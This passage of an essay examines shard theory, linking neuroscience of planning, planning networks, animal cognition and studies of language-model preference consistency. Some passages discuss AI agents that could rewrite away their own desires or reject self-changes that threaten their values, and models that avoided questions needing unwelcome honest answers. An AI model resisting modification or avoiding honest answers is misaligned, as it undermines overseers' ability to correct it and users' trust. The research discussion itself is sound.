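The Qwen-3 models gained some foresight as they grew, and Udell's argument about the brain also relies on size. A bigger neocortex could store more ready-made responses, though Ginsberg's count suggests that these soon become too few to cover new combinations of circumstances. It could contain richer features for all its circuits to share, so that one rule about things within reach covers keys as well as juice. Or it could give circuits more room to work on one another's results, which an agent needs to look several steps ahead. An extra piece of cortex could supply any of these, depending on what it connects to and how it learns.

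### Learning from scratch

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, describes a part of the brain as learning from scratch if its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning. He estimates that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume learns this way, including the neocortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum.

A cortex that learns from scratch can still start with wiring that isn't random. The Sokoban network also learned from scratch, but within a layout its designers had chosen. Genes could likewise determine which areas of cortex connect and how the connections change, without specifying what juice looks like.

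It is hard to establish how blank the cortex is. Some neurons in a kitten's visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles before the kitten has seen anything. This response may be innate, or spontaneous activity in the retina may have trained those neurons before the kitten's eyes opened.

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit, and that areas differ mainly in what they connect to. If so, evolution could have enlarged the human cortex largely by adding copies of that circuit. Experiments by Mriganka Sur's group support his proposal. When they rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as neurons in the visual cortex do.

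In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, Jeff Hawkins argues that each cortical column, a small patch running through the full thickness of the cortex, learns models of whole objects. Suppose three fingers touch a cup. The column for one fingertip might narrow the object down to a cup or a bowl, another to a cup or a jug, and a third to a cup or a lamp. In a process Hawkins calls voting, the columns would then exchange their candidates and settle on the only one they share, the cup.

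In Hawkins's theory, each cortical column also predicts what a finger will feel after it moves, so each has a small world model. But the columns' vote only identifies the object and doesn't determine what to do with it. To plan, the columns would also have to represent a cup as tipped over while it is still upright, and use that prediction to guide the hand.

The uniformity is only approximate. In monkeys and people, the primary visual cortex has about twice as many neurons under each square millimetre as most other areas. The motor cortex has at most a faint layer 4, the layer that receives much of the sensory input in other areas. In monkeys, neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, have many times more contact points for incoming signals than neurons in the primary visual cortex. All these areas might still use the same learning rule, but copies of one circuit can do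 different jobs if they have different connections. Adding more copies therefore wouldn't necessarily add the ability to plan.

### Small injuries in one place

If pieces of cortex were interchangeable, losing a small piece would affect planning about equally wherever it was. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) compared 10 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, with 8 patients with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people of similar age. Each person played 40 games of Four-in-a-Row against computer opponents that got harder after two wins and easier after a loss. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so nobody can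 learn a response to each one.

The prefrontal patients played worse than both other groups. To find out why, Holton and colleagues fitted a model to each person's moves. The model scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, and explores the most promising moves first. The researchers ran each fitted model on 5,482 positions from real games and measured how many moves ahead it searched. The models fitted to the prefrontal patients searched less far ahead and were more likely to miss important features.

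These patients had a median of only 8.5 cubic centimetres of damage, less than 1 per cent of a typical adult brain. This suggests that the location of damage matters a great deal, although the groups were small and three of the ten patients also had damage in nearby areas. The measure of foresight also depends on the model correctly describing how people choose moves.

Holton and colleagues had earlier given the two-step task to a larger sample that included 30 patients with prefrontal damage. The groups didn't differ, but none showed much sign of planning, so we can't conclude that simple planning survives the damage.

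Routine behaviour often survives prefrontal damage. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which such damage left stimulus-response associations and repeated choices intact but caused trouble when a rule reversed or when different goals became valuable at different times. One would expect this pattern if the small shards survived but lost access to something they needed for planning.

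Part of what they lose may be working memory. *The prefrontal cortex* discusses the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people find a sequence of moves from a starting arrangement to a target. Damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the upper sides of the frontal lobes, impairs this kind of planning. People must keep an imagined arrangement in mind while they work out the next move.

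Recordings from monkeys show what such a memory might contain. *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026) describes a 2006 experiment by Mushiake and colleagues, in which monkeys moved a cursor across a grid to a goal they had to remember. Activity in the prefrontal cortex reflected both the goal's position and the directions of the monkey's upcoming moves. Pairs of neurons there are also connected in both directions more often than expected by chance, which could help them keep a pattern active. But visual cortex also has more of these two-way connections than expected, so they alone don't make an area suitable for planning.

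### Releasing one action

The basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, help select which action to take. Their output normally inhibits movement circuits. Signals for several possible actions arrive at the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, and the strongest signal lifts the inhibition on its own action while the others stay blocked. Lampreys, jawless fish with no neocortex, have much the same arrangement, so animals could select between competing actions long before they had a cortex like ours.

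In people, these circuits also seem to take part in planning. *Neuroimaging studies of striatum in cognition part II* reports that activity in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, rose in healthy people as Tower of London problems became harder. Patients with early Parkinson's disease, which deprives the striatum of dopamine, took longer to plan their moves. Brain scans alone can't show whether the caudate selects between imagined moves or merely responds to the effort. But using one selection circuit for both real and imagined moves would be more efficient than having a separate circuit for each.

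### A network that learned when to think

The hippocampus, a structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe, may supply the imagined routes. Many of its neurons each fire when an animal is in a particular place. When a rat pauses in a maze, the neurons for places along a route often fire in sequence within a fraction of a second, a pattern neuroscientists call replay.

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built a network to show how replay could help an animal plan. The network moves around a four-by-four grid with walls between some squares and a hidden goal. Whenever it reaches the goal, it earns a reward, restarts from a random square, and has to find the goal again. After 20 seconds of simulated time, a new episode begins with new walls and a new goal.

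The network has 100 units that repeatedly work on their own earlier results. At each step it can move in one of four directions, which takes 400 milliseconds, or it can think, which takes 120. Thinking works like this:

1. The network picks a move in its usual way but doesn't carry it out.
2. Its world model predicts which square the move would lead to.
3. The program gives the network the input it would receive on that square, and the network picks another move.
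4. This continues until the imagined route reaches the place where the network expects the goal to be, or for eight moves.
5. The program restores the network's earlier state and tells it which moves it imagined and whether they reached the goal.

Jensen and colleagues call this a rollout. A rollout takes three-tenths as long as a move, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the journey by more than that time on average. After training, rollouts made up about 30 per cent of the network's steps. The network earned less reward when it could not perform rollouts, and also when it performed the same number at random moments.

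A rollout that reached the goal made the network more likely to take the rollout's first step, while one that missed made it less likely. The researchers compared the two outcomes from the same square in the same maze, with the network in the same internal state, so the difference came from the rollout. When they withheld rollout results, thinking helped far less. The network's choice therefore depends on its forecast, which meets the earlier definition of planning.

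The modellers built in much of this ability. They supplied the option to think, the loop that treats an imagined square as real, and the format of the results. They also trained the world model directly, by correcting the network's predictions of its next square and of the goal's position. Over 8 million episodes, the network learned how to move, where moves lead, when to think, and how to use the results. Training never directly encouraged it to imagine informative routes.

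The learned habit of thinking is quite like a shard. It has a trigger, such as arriving on a new square far from the goal, and a response, which is to start a rollout. Reward strengthened the habit because rollouts led to more rewards. But the machinery that runs the rollout is separate from the habit, which fits Pope and Turner's view that simple shards influence a planner.

Versions of the network with 60 or 80 units often made more rollouts than the version with 100 units, and networks of every size made fewer as training went on. In this design, extra units seem mostly to improve immediate reactions, so a larger network needs to plan less. This complicates the argument that size leads to planning, because here a network can become more capable while planning less.

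The comparison with people is only moderately encouraging. When 94 people played the same game, they too paused for longer when they were far from the goal or had just landed on a new square. But the correlation between a person's thinking time and the network's tendency to make a rollout was only 0.19, and it fell to 0.07 after controlling for distance to the goal. Distance alone had a correlation of 0.27 with thinking time. People also played well after reading some instructions, whereas the network needed millions of episodes. Jensen and colleagues suggest that people may have a general planning procedure they can apply to a newly learned map. The network had to learn the map at the same time as it learned how to use rollouts.

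### Whether rats plan by replay

Jensen and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from rats that repeatedly returned to a learned home location in a maze and, between returns, searched for a reward in an unpredictable place. The replayed routes avoided walls and passed through the home location more often than chance would predict. When a replay reached home, the rat's next move was more likely to match the first step of the replay. This didn't happen before searches, when the rats couldn't know where to go. During pauses with at least three replays, later replays were more likely than earlier ones to reach home.

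These patterns fit the model, but a rat might also replay the route home because it already intended to go there. Other experiments point away from planning. *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes one in which replay was unrelated to the animal's next choice and more often covered places that had brought reward before or that the animal hadn't visited recently. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* argues that replay mainly strengthens and reorganises memories, although it allows that decision-making circuits could sometimes use the results.

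Replay might support both planning and memory at different times. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After learning the outcome, they replayed paths they had recently visited less often. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes another experiment, in which people learned a loop of nine objects and judged offers by working out which objects they would pass on the way round. Among those whose choices suggested planning, brain activity reflected a step-by-step simulation of the journey. These findings make it fairly likely that people use such sequences to plan, but the evidence in rats is weaker than the resemblance between replay and rollouts suggests.

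The hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex may not need to store complete routes. In *REMI*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2025) use a model to show that rules for short steps between places can extend to long paths, much as they do on the twelve-square map.

### A copy of the map for each future moment

The later theory by Jensen and colleagues explains how the prefrontal cortex could plan in a familiar place without imagining routes one after another. It works like several copies of the twelve-square map, one for the present, one for a move from now, one for two moves from now, and so on. Each neuron stands for one square at one time. Neurons for neighbouring squares at successive times excite each other, because a single journey could include both. Neurons for different squares at the same time inhibit each other, because the agent can't be in two places at once.

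The agent's present position feeds into the first copy, and expected rewards feed into the copies for the times when they will be available. If someone has a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four, the restaurant is attractive in the two-hour copy and the cinema in the four-hour copy. The activity settles into a continuous route that reaches each place at the right time. After each move, every copy receives the contents of the next one.

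Jensen and colleagues also trained ordinary recurrent networks on a task in which the reward on every square changed from moment to moment. These networks developed much the same arrangement. The connections between their groups of neurons for successive moments had a correlation of 0.91 with the layout of the squares, compared with 0.72 for other layouts. Networks with too few units failed the task, and those trained on easier tasks didn't reliably develop the arrangement. However, the networks learned from examples of the best moves, so the experiment doesn't show that reward alone would produce the arrangement.

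In this design, each further step of planning needs one more copy of the map, so doubling the number of neurons roughly doubles how far ahead the cortex can plan, whereas doubling the size of an arbitrary reaction table adds only one input. The same amount of extra cortex could extend a plan by many steps or add almost nothing, depending on its connections.

Reviewers of an earlier version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* raised two important objections: the examples require planning only a few steps ahead, and the network receives advance information about which squares will be rewarding at which times. One reviewer suspected that this information already solves most of the planning problem. That seems too strong, because a list of rewards doesn't include the route from one to the next. But a brain also has to predict the rewards, and the theory assumes that it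 has already done so.

### Byrnes's steering subsystem

Byrnes's account gives the source of reward a larger role in planning. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, and a steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely specify the steering subsystem, which produces innate reactions to things like pain and sweetness. When the cortex comes up with a thought, such as a plan to visit a friend, other learned circuits predict how the steering subsystem would react to what the thought involves. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with signals from the body, and its response helps determine whether the person keeps the thought or drops it.

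In shard theory, the hardwired part of the brain influences plans by training learned circuits. In Byrnes's account, it also evaluates plans as the person forms them. A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge illustrates the difference. Rats learned that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then made the rats salt-deprived for the first time in their lives, and the rats eagerly approached the lever before they had tasted salt in that state. No past reward had strengthened this behaviour. Byrnes's account explains it easily, because the lever still predicts salt and the hardwired steering subsystem now responds to salt differently. A shard theorist could say that the body's state changes how a learned prediction affects behaviour, but that moves shard theory closer to Byrnes's account.

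Some differences between shard theory and Byrnes's theory are smaller than they look. LawrenceC's summary of shard theory says that Byrnes treats complex drives such as disgust as hardwired, whereas shard theory holds that only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions are hardwired. Byrnes replied that he more or less accepts the same restriction. He thinks disgust has an innate part, a learned part in the world model, and another learned part that feeds into a hardwired system in the brainstem. That system also receives tastes and smells directly, so a person can feel disgust without having learned to. He had no firm view on how people come to defer to authority, but thought ordinary reward learning could produce a rule such as "Don't mess with Elodie or she'll beat me up".

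In Byrnes's model, the cortex uses the same general machinery to plan about salt, friends and careers, so it doesn't need a separate planner for each value. The steering subsystem can influence all of these plans without being able to plan.

### Mice and crows

Some animals can navigate well with very little neocortex. In *Mice in the Manhattan Maze* (2024), Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues tested mutant mice born without a hippocampus and most of the neocortex. The researchers could reconnect the maze's corridors to make new maps, each requiring nine correct turns. The mutants took about three times as long as normal mice to solve their first map, but they eventually found near-optimal routes and learned later maps faster. One remembered a map for two months.

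These results show that a mouse can learn complicated routes without most of its neocortex, which fits the evidence that routine behaviour survives prefrontal damage. They don't establish that the mutants plan, because a mouse that makes many trips through an unchanged maze can learn each turn by reward. Closing a familiar corridor would be a better test of planning. The mutants' brains also developed without these structures, so other regions may have taken over tasks that they couldn't take over after an adult injury.

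Birds have no six-layered neocortex, but *Formalizing planning and information search in naturalistic decision-making*, by Hunt, Daw and colleagues, discusses planning in both mammals and birds. In a 2007 experiment by Caroline Raby and colleagues, scrub jays, which belong to the corvid family along with crows and ravens, woke up in two rooms on alternate days and got breakfast in only one of them. When the jays could later store nuts in either room, they stored more in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, the two rooms provided different breakfast foods, and the jays tended to store in each room the food it lacked.

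In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens chose a tool for opening a box before the box was available, even when they had to wait until the next day. Jonathan Redshaw and colleagues objected that the ravens had already learned to associate the tool with food, so they might have picked it up out of habit. Johan Lind then simulated a learner that reproduced the ravens' success through association, without imagining the future. The objection is strong because the tool was the only object on offer that the ravens had learned to associate with food. It is weaker for the jays' second experiment, in which each food was better in one room than in the other, though a learned dislike of storing the same food in the same place might explain that result.

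In 2019 Romana Gruber and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a problem in which they had to use one tool to get another, with each stage hidden from the others. The crows had to remember what was at each stage and choose the tool that the next one required. Several succeeded, which is better evidence of planning because the right choice depended on what was behind a barrier. But the crows had already been trained on the separate steps, so it is hard to rule out learned rules completely.

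If corvids do plan, a layered neocortex isn't necessary, though wiring may still matter. Corvids have as many neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex, as some monkeys with much larger brains. A region at the back of the pallium receives plenty of dopamine and holds information in working memory, much as the prefrontal cortex does. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and owls cross in a pattern resembling the columns and layers of cortex. Birds may therefore have evolved similar connections in a different anatomical form.

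### Which account the brain supports

The brain evidence gives the least support to the idea that each large shard has its own planner. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can disrupt play in a board game, and Holton and colleagues note that it also disrupts the Tower of London task and real-world errands. Because these tasks serve quite different aims, a shared planner is the simpler explanation. The evidence isn't decisive, since nobody in these studies checked whether a patient could still plan normally for one kind of reward but not another.

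The evidence best fits a planner that develops alongside the shards and serves many of them. This planner is spread across several brain areas, probably including prefrontal circuits that hold a goal and future actions, basal ganglia circuits that select among actions, and, at least sometimes, hippocampal sequences that represent possible routes. Many simple parts may combine within it, as they do on the twelve-square map, so the idea that a collection can plan when none of its members can is also partly right. But the parts that combine are neurons and local circuits with suitable connections, rather than shards for things like juice or friendship.

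If this is right, a person with damage to shared planning circuits should still want juice, company and a win at Four-in-a-Row, but plan fewer steps ahead for all of them.

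## How conflicting shards could produce one plan

Someone who wants juice, company and a win at Four-in-a-Row may have time for only one of them. A shared planner can work out how to get each, and shard theorists think the combined influence of the shards determines which plan the person follows. If that influence shifts from moment to moment, an agent could carry out every plan skilfully and still keep changing its aims.

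### Bidding for half-formed plans

In Pope and Turner's account, a plan begins as a stub, a half-formed idea such as "go into town". Thinking of the stub activates some shards. Each active shard "bids" for or against the stub by making the person more or less likely to keep developing it. If the person does keep developing it, they add a step, which activates other shards, and the process repeats until they act.

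Past reward shapes the shards' bids. If remembering the taste of juice at the right moment used to lead to plans that ended in juice, reward strengthened the circuit that brings up the memory. The juice shard therefore doesn't need to represent how the planner works. But a trick that the baby's brain has never tried is no more likely to appear just because it would work well.

Planning of this sort resembles greedy search, which always extends whichever option currently looks best. It takes little computation because the brain doesn't have to compare every complete plan, but it can miss good plans that start badly. If visiting a friend begins with an awkward phone call, shards may bid only against the call, and the person never imagines the visit. Shards that respond to where a plan leads can prevent this, but only if the world model predicts the outcome before the plan is rejected.

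### Three shards on a free afternoon

Suppose a person has shards for friendship, cake and exercise, and three plans for Saturday afternoon: cycling across town to visit a friend, swimming alone, or going to a bakery with friendly staff. The table shows how strongly each shard bids for each plan. A negative number is a bid against the plan.

| Plan | Friendship | Cake | Exercise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
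| Visit | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Swim | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bakery | 1 | 4 | −3 | 2 |

If the three shards always count equally, the person prefers the visit to the swim and the swim to the bakery. Other fixed weights could change the order. For example, doubling the cake shard's weight raises the bakery's score to 6 and puts it first. But with any fixed weights, each plan has the same score whatever the alternatives are, so the preferences can't form a cycle.

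Now suppose that a shard counts only when one of the options in view triggers it. The thought of the friend triggers the friendship shard, the thought of the bakery triggers the cake shard, and the thought of the pool triggers the exercise shard. Cycling is exercise too, but the person doesn't think of it that way unless the pool has brought exercise to mind. The bids stay the same, and the person considers two plans at a time:

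- Visit or swim: friendship and exercise count. The visit scores 3 + 2 = 5 and the swim scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the person chooses the visit.
- Swim or bakery: cake and exercise count. The swim scores 0 + 3 = 3 and the bakery scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the person chooses the swim.
- Bakery or visit: friendship and cake count. The bakery scores 1 + 4 = 5 and the visit scores 3 + 0 = 3, so the person chooses the bakery.

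The person prefers the visit to the swim, the swim to the bakery, and the bakery to the visit. If they had booked the swim, they might pay a pound to change to the visit, another to change to the bakery, and a third to change back to the swim, leaving them with their original booking and three pounds less.

In the same example, mentioning a third option can reverse the choice. The bakery wins when the only options are the bakery and the visit. If someone mentions the pool, all three shards count and the visit wins with 5, although the person has no intention of swimming.

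The inconsistency comes entirely from which shards are active when the person compares the plans. The person can still plan well, finding the best cycle route, checking when the pool opens and reaching the bakery before the bread sells out.

### Udell's negotiating shards

In *Shard Theory*, Udell suggests modelling a person's large, intelligent shards as players in a negotiation game whose interests partly conflict and partly overlap. Each shard can affect the world only through its connections to other shards, the body's movements, and the predictive learning that trains the whole network.

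Udell's example of poor negotiation is someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars. Most of the time, a coalition of shards keeps the drinking shard inactive by avoiding anything to do with alcohol. When a reminder gets through, the drinking shard activates and takes over. In terms of the Saturday example, the weights have changed. Many people negotiate better in the case of heroin. They know it would be intensely rewarding but foresee that their other values would count for little afterwards, so they never try it.

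Udell claims that shards negotiating perfectly would together behave roughly as if they were maximising a blended utility function, a single score to which each shard contributes a term. He thinks that a complete utility function, which would rank all possible worlds, is far too big for a brain to represent, and that shards are a limited brain's approximation of one.

A standard result in economics supports the claim under certain conditions. Suppose each shard could score every outcome, and the shards settled on a plan that no alternative could improve for one of them without being worse for another. If they could also agree to settle matters by lottery, there would always be weights for which the plan maximises

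w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃,

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the three shards' scores.

However, these weights come from one bargain. If the shards bargained anew for every choice, the weights could differ each time and the cycle could return. To act on a single utility function, the shards would have to agree once on a policy for all future choices. The person in the example would have to decide in advance how much exercise matters, including on afternoons when nobody mentions the pool.

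Udell thinks moral philosophy may be an attempt to reach such an agreement by finding one rule that satisfies each shard in the situations where that shard is active. Philosophers similarly test a theory against their intuitions about particular cases. The rule's implications for other situations remain open.

All this requires a lot from the shards, and one sceptic doubted that shards in the brain use sophisticated game theory with each other, or that coalitions of shards would be what preserves an AI's values. The sceptic left open other possibilities, including a single shard that judges actions by their consequences and many shards that merge into something that does.

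### Whether shards can outmanoeuvre one another

Udell also predicts that agentic shards, which pursue goals strategically, "will completely route around" simple shards with conflicting ends. An agentic exercise shard might make the person cycle home along a street without a bakery. The cake shard would then rarely activate or receive reward, and it would gradually lose influence.

Pope and Turner deny that shards are full subagents, but their account can produce the same detour. The planner predicts that a person who takes the usual street will pass the bakery and go in. This prediction activates the exercise shard, which bids against that street. If only the sight and smell of cake activate the cake shard, the prediction doesn't trigger it, so it makes no opposing bid. One shard can therefore keep another from influencing the plan without scheming, as long as predictions trigger the first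 shard but not the second. This explanation is easier to believe than Udell's because it needs only one planner, which the shards share.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, developed a related model in a series of essays that began in 2019. Sotala's subagents are parts of a mind with their own beliefs and goals, and they communicate through a shared workspace that all of them can read. This is closer to Soar's rules and working memory than to negotiation. Sotala draws on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that distinguishes managers, the parts that try to keep the person out of painful situations, from firefighters, the parts that act drastically once the person is in pain.

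Sotala's model and Udell's explain binge drinking differently. In Udell's account, a reminder of alcohol activates a shard that alcohol has rewarded, so walking past a bar should raise the risk of a binge even on a good day. In Sotala's, a firefighter subagent drinks to stop distress, so a humiliating phone call should raise the risk even with no bar nearby. Both could be true of the same person. Subagent models also allow parts with innate desires, whereas shard theory requires that past reward built every shard.

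### The missing rule for combining bids

AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC) objects that shard theory leaves out most of the mechanism, including what form a bid takes, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has, and how the bids combine into an action. Chan also points out that nobody has a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding the shards in an agent.

In the Saturday example, the person's choice depends on how the bids are combined. If the bids add up and all three shards count, the person visits the friend. If the strongest single bid wins, the person goes to the bakery, because the cake shard's bid of 4 is the highest in the table. Shard theory is compatible with either rule, so someone who knew all nine bids still couldn't use the theory to predict where the person would go.

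Studies of particular systems fill in some of the missing detail. The last layers of the maze network seem to add up support for each step, the basal ganglia release the action with the strongest signal, and in the Sokoban network competing routes weaken each other where they meet. These three rules differ, which suggests that training the parts with reward doesn't lead to any single rule for combining them. Chan's objection therefore still applies to shard theory as a general account, though researchers can answer it for individual networks. Turner had already conceded much of this in his reply to a similar complaint from Ngo.

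### From many heuristics to one goal

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, accepts that minds start out as collections of heuristics but argues in *Value Formation* that capable ones don't stay that way. In his account, training gradually combines what separate heuristics learn into a shared world model, because pooling that knowledge helps an agent predict better. For example, one circuit may learn what cats look like while another learns about mice, and combining the two helps because a cat's presence changes the chance of finding a mouse. Heuristics that conflict or build on one another also need a common signal for how strongly each is active.

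If fixed heuristics aren't enough for a complicated environment, training adds a general-purpose planner, which takes a world model and a target and finds actions that reach the target. Ruthenis argues that the heuristics will direct this planner. If training simply aimed it at reward, the planner would bypass the heuristics, which contain a lot of knowledge that the world model lacks. The heuristics can set the planner's targets, steer it away from some ideas, or override its recommendation, as when someone staggers back from a sudden threat.

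The planner then begins to work out what the heuristics are for by observing when each one activates and imagining how it would respond in other situations. It may find, for example, that a group of chess habits all serve to win chess games. Once the planner has made this goal explicit, it can pursue it in ways the habits never covered. Ruthenis expects the planner eventually to compile all such goals into one, for three main reasons: an agent with conflicting heuristics works against itself, consulting a long list of separate rules is slow, and a single goal can still guide the agent in unfamiliar situations.

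A reader sympathetic to shard theory asked what makes a world model "explicit", and whether a connection between a circuit that detects cats and one that represents animals would count. Ruthenis answered that knowledge is explicit if the planner can access and use it. This is a reasonable test, and it matches the earlier distinction between containing a model and planning with one. But it assumes the planner is separate from the heuristics, which some shard theorists reject.

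Ruthenis's example about spiders shows the disagreement most clearly. Someone bets that they can sleep in a haunted house. They don't imagine the night in detail, so they never think of spiders, and the shard that opposes spiders stays inactive. They wake up with a spider on their nose. If they had noticed their own dislike of spiders, they could have made "no spiders" a condition of any plan and thought to check the house.

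A critic replied that checking isn't enough. If the check shows that the house has spiders, something still has to make the person drop the plan. According to the critic, the old spider shard does this, because the word "spiders" now activates it. The critic saw no separate planner. On this view, planning is shards running repeatedly on their own outputs, as a language model does when it continues its own text.

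Both seem partly right. An explicit goal extends a value to situations that the shard would have missed, and a value wouldn't change any decision if nothing in the mind acted on it. Evidence can settle the dispute over a separate planner case by case, and the networks and brains described so far suggest that planning machinery often serves several aims.

The prediction that an agent will compile its shards into a single goal has much less support. In the maze network, the cheese and the corner remained separate targets. In the chess network Leela, a bias towards caution overrode winning moves it had already computed. But neither network can examine its own heuristics, so neither is a fair test of what a reflective agent would do. People can reflect, and few of them replace their ordinary concerns with one principle. Ruthenis answers that most people don't take their philosophical conclusions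 seriously and that a superintelligent system would.

An agent can also become consistent in a less drastic way. One shard theorist imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, so in the long run it ends up with fewer of both. The agent therefore has a reason to stop interfering with itself and become consistent, at least in situations it expects to meet, but this gives it no reason to adopt a goal that sacrifices dogs or diamonds. The three wasted pounds in the Saturday example are a similar reason to fix the weights.

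### Desires that the agent would rather lose

A conflict between desires might end in compromise, or the agent might get rid of one of them. Steven Byrnes points out that an agent that can think about its own desires may want to be rid of some, as people do when they ask a friend to hide the cigarettes. An agent that could rewrite itself might erase such a desire, and a blended utility function would then contain no term for it.

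An example from Byrnes's work shows how a person can act against a current feeling. Someone who feels sick has to order a cake for next week. The thought of the cake is unpleasant, although they know they will enjoy it when it arrives. They may order it anyway, perhaps by thinking of themselves as a sensible person who plans ahead, which brings in other motives that outweigh the disgust.

A motive like "be a sensible person" has an advantage over a craving because it is active when the person reflects. One commenter on shard theory made the same point by distinguishing the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it from the belief that eating ice cream is valuable in itself. Someone deciding what kind of person to be might treat the urge as a quirk to work around.

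One could reply that reflection is another context, in which training can reward some conclusions and not others. This is fair, but then a shard's strength in daily life is a poor guide to whether it will survive, because the shard may have no influence over decisions about what to want. A theory of which desires last would need to explain which shards are active during reflection, and shard theory doesn't yet do this.

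### Soares on the diamond plan

Turner's 2022 *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* sketched a way to train an AI to value diamonds. The agent would first learn by predicting and imitating, then earn reward for reaching diamonds in increasingly hard tasks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that this wouldn't produce a capable general agent. He argued that training only about diamonds would yield an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. To make it think, developers would have to set it tasks that require thought, and reward would then also strengthen other aims, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

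The reply to Soares was that the plan already includes tasks that require thought. The agent would get diamonds by walking to them, winning games of chess against itself, and solving real-world mazes. It would acquire other values too, but these needn't be a problem as long as it also has a strong diamond shard.

The reply answers the narrow version of the objection, since a diamond reward can follow a difficult task. But Soares is right that choosing diamonds as the reward doesn't give an agent the ability to earn them. An agent rewarded with a diamond at the end of a chess game learns chess only because chess is hard. It learns about planning from the demands of the task, and could have learned much the same with rubies as the reward. This fits the Sokoban network, whose kernels learned to plan because the levels required it.

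Soares also worried that the agent might come to value glittering things, or being near diamonds, instead of diamonds, and that small differences in how it resolves its conflicts could lead to very different values. For example, Soares observes that many people who could never kill a hundred thousand people one by one could still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might decide to care about distant people as much as those in front of them, or to care about nearby people as little as distant ones. People also don't necessarily resolve a conflict in favor of their strongest feeling. Someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it may decide the unease is right.

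Shard theorists answer that an agent which mainly values diamonds will reject changes to itself that it expects to lead to fewer diamonds. This is a good argument if the diamond shard already controls the agent's decisions about changing itself, but it doesn't show that training would give the shard that control. Turner added a note in December 2022 that the proposal doesn't aim for an agent that maximises only diamonds, which he considers extremely hard to build.

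### Do stronger models have more consistent preferences?

Nobody can yet list the shards of a large language model, but researchers can check its choices for cycles like the one on Saturday afternoon. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the sets the researchers sampled, the share with a cycle fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1 per cent in the largest.

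They also fitted a utility model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ turns the gap between two outcomes into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

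These are stated preferences, because the models' choices had no consequences for them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out, or at least begin, whichever task they chose. The tasks included sorting shorter or longer lists, answering questions, and doing professional work. Again, more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Unexpectedly, the models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and they preferred questions that resembled what they wrote when free to write anything.

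Wang and colleagues cite two other studies that found less consistency. Yamin and colleagues compared models' stated and revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence. Shen, Clark and Mitra found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a consistent ranking motivates a model to work harder. They first fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, and the rankings predicted new choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that a sponsor would fund an outcome near the top or the bottom of its ranking if its entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

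Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They should have won more often if the rankings worked as incentives. The models had room to improve, since adding a strong plea for effort produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time. Entries written for harmful causes won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor.

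The rankings predict further choices of the same kind, but they don't seem to work as general motives. The effect of harmful causes looks more like a shard, because a certain kind of content triggers a learned reaction that changes behaviour. That reading is speculative because Zhou and Ackerman didn't look inside the models.

### What the consistency tests average away

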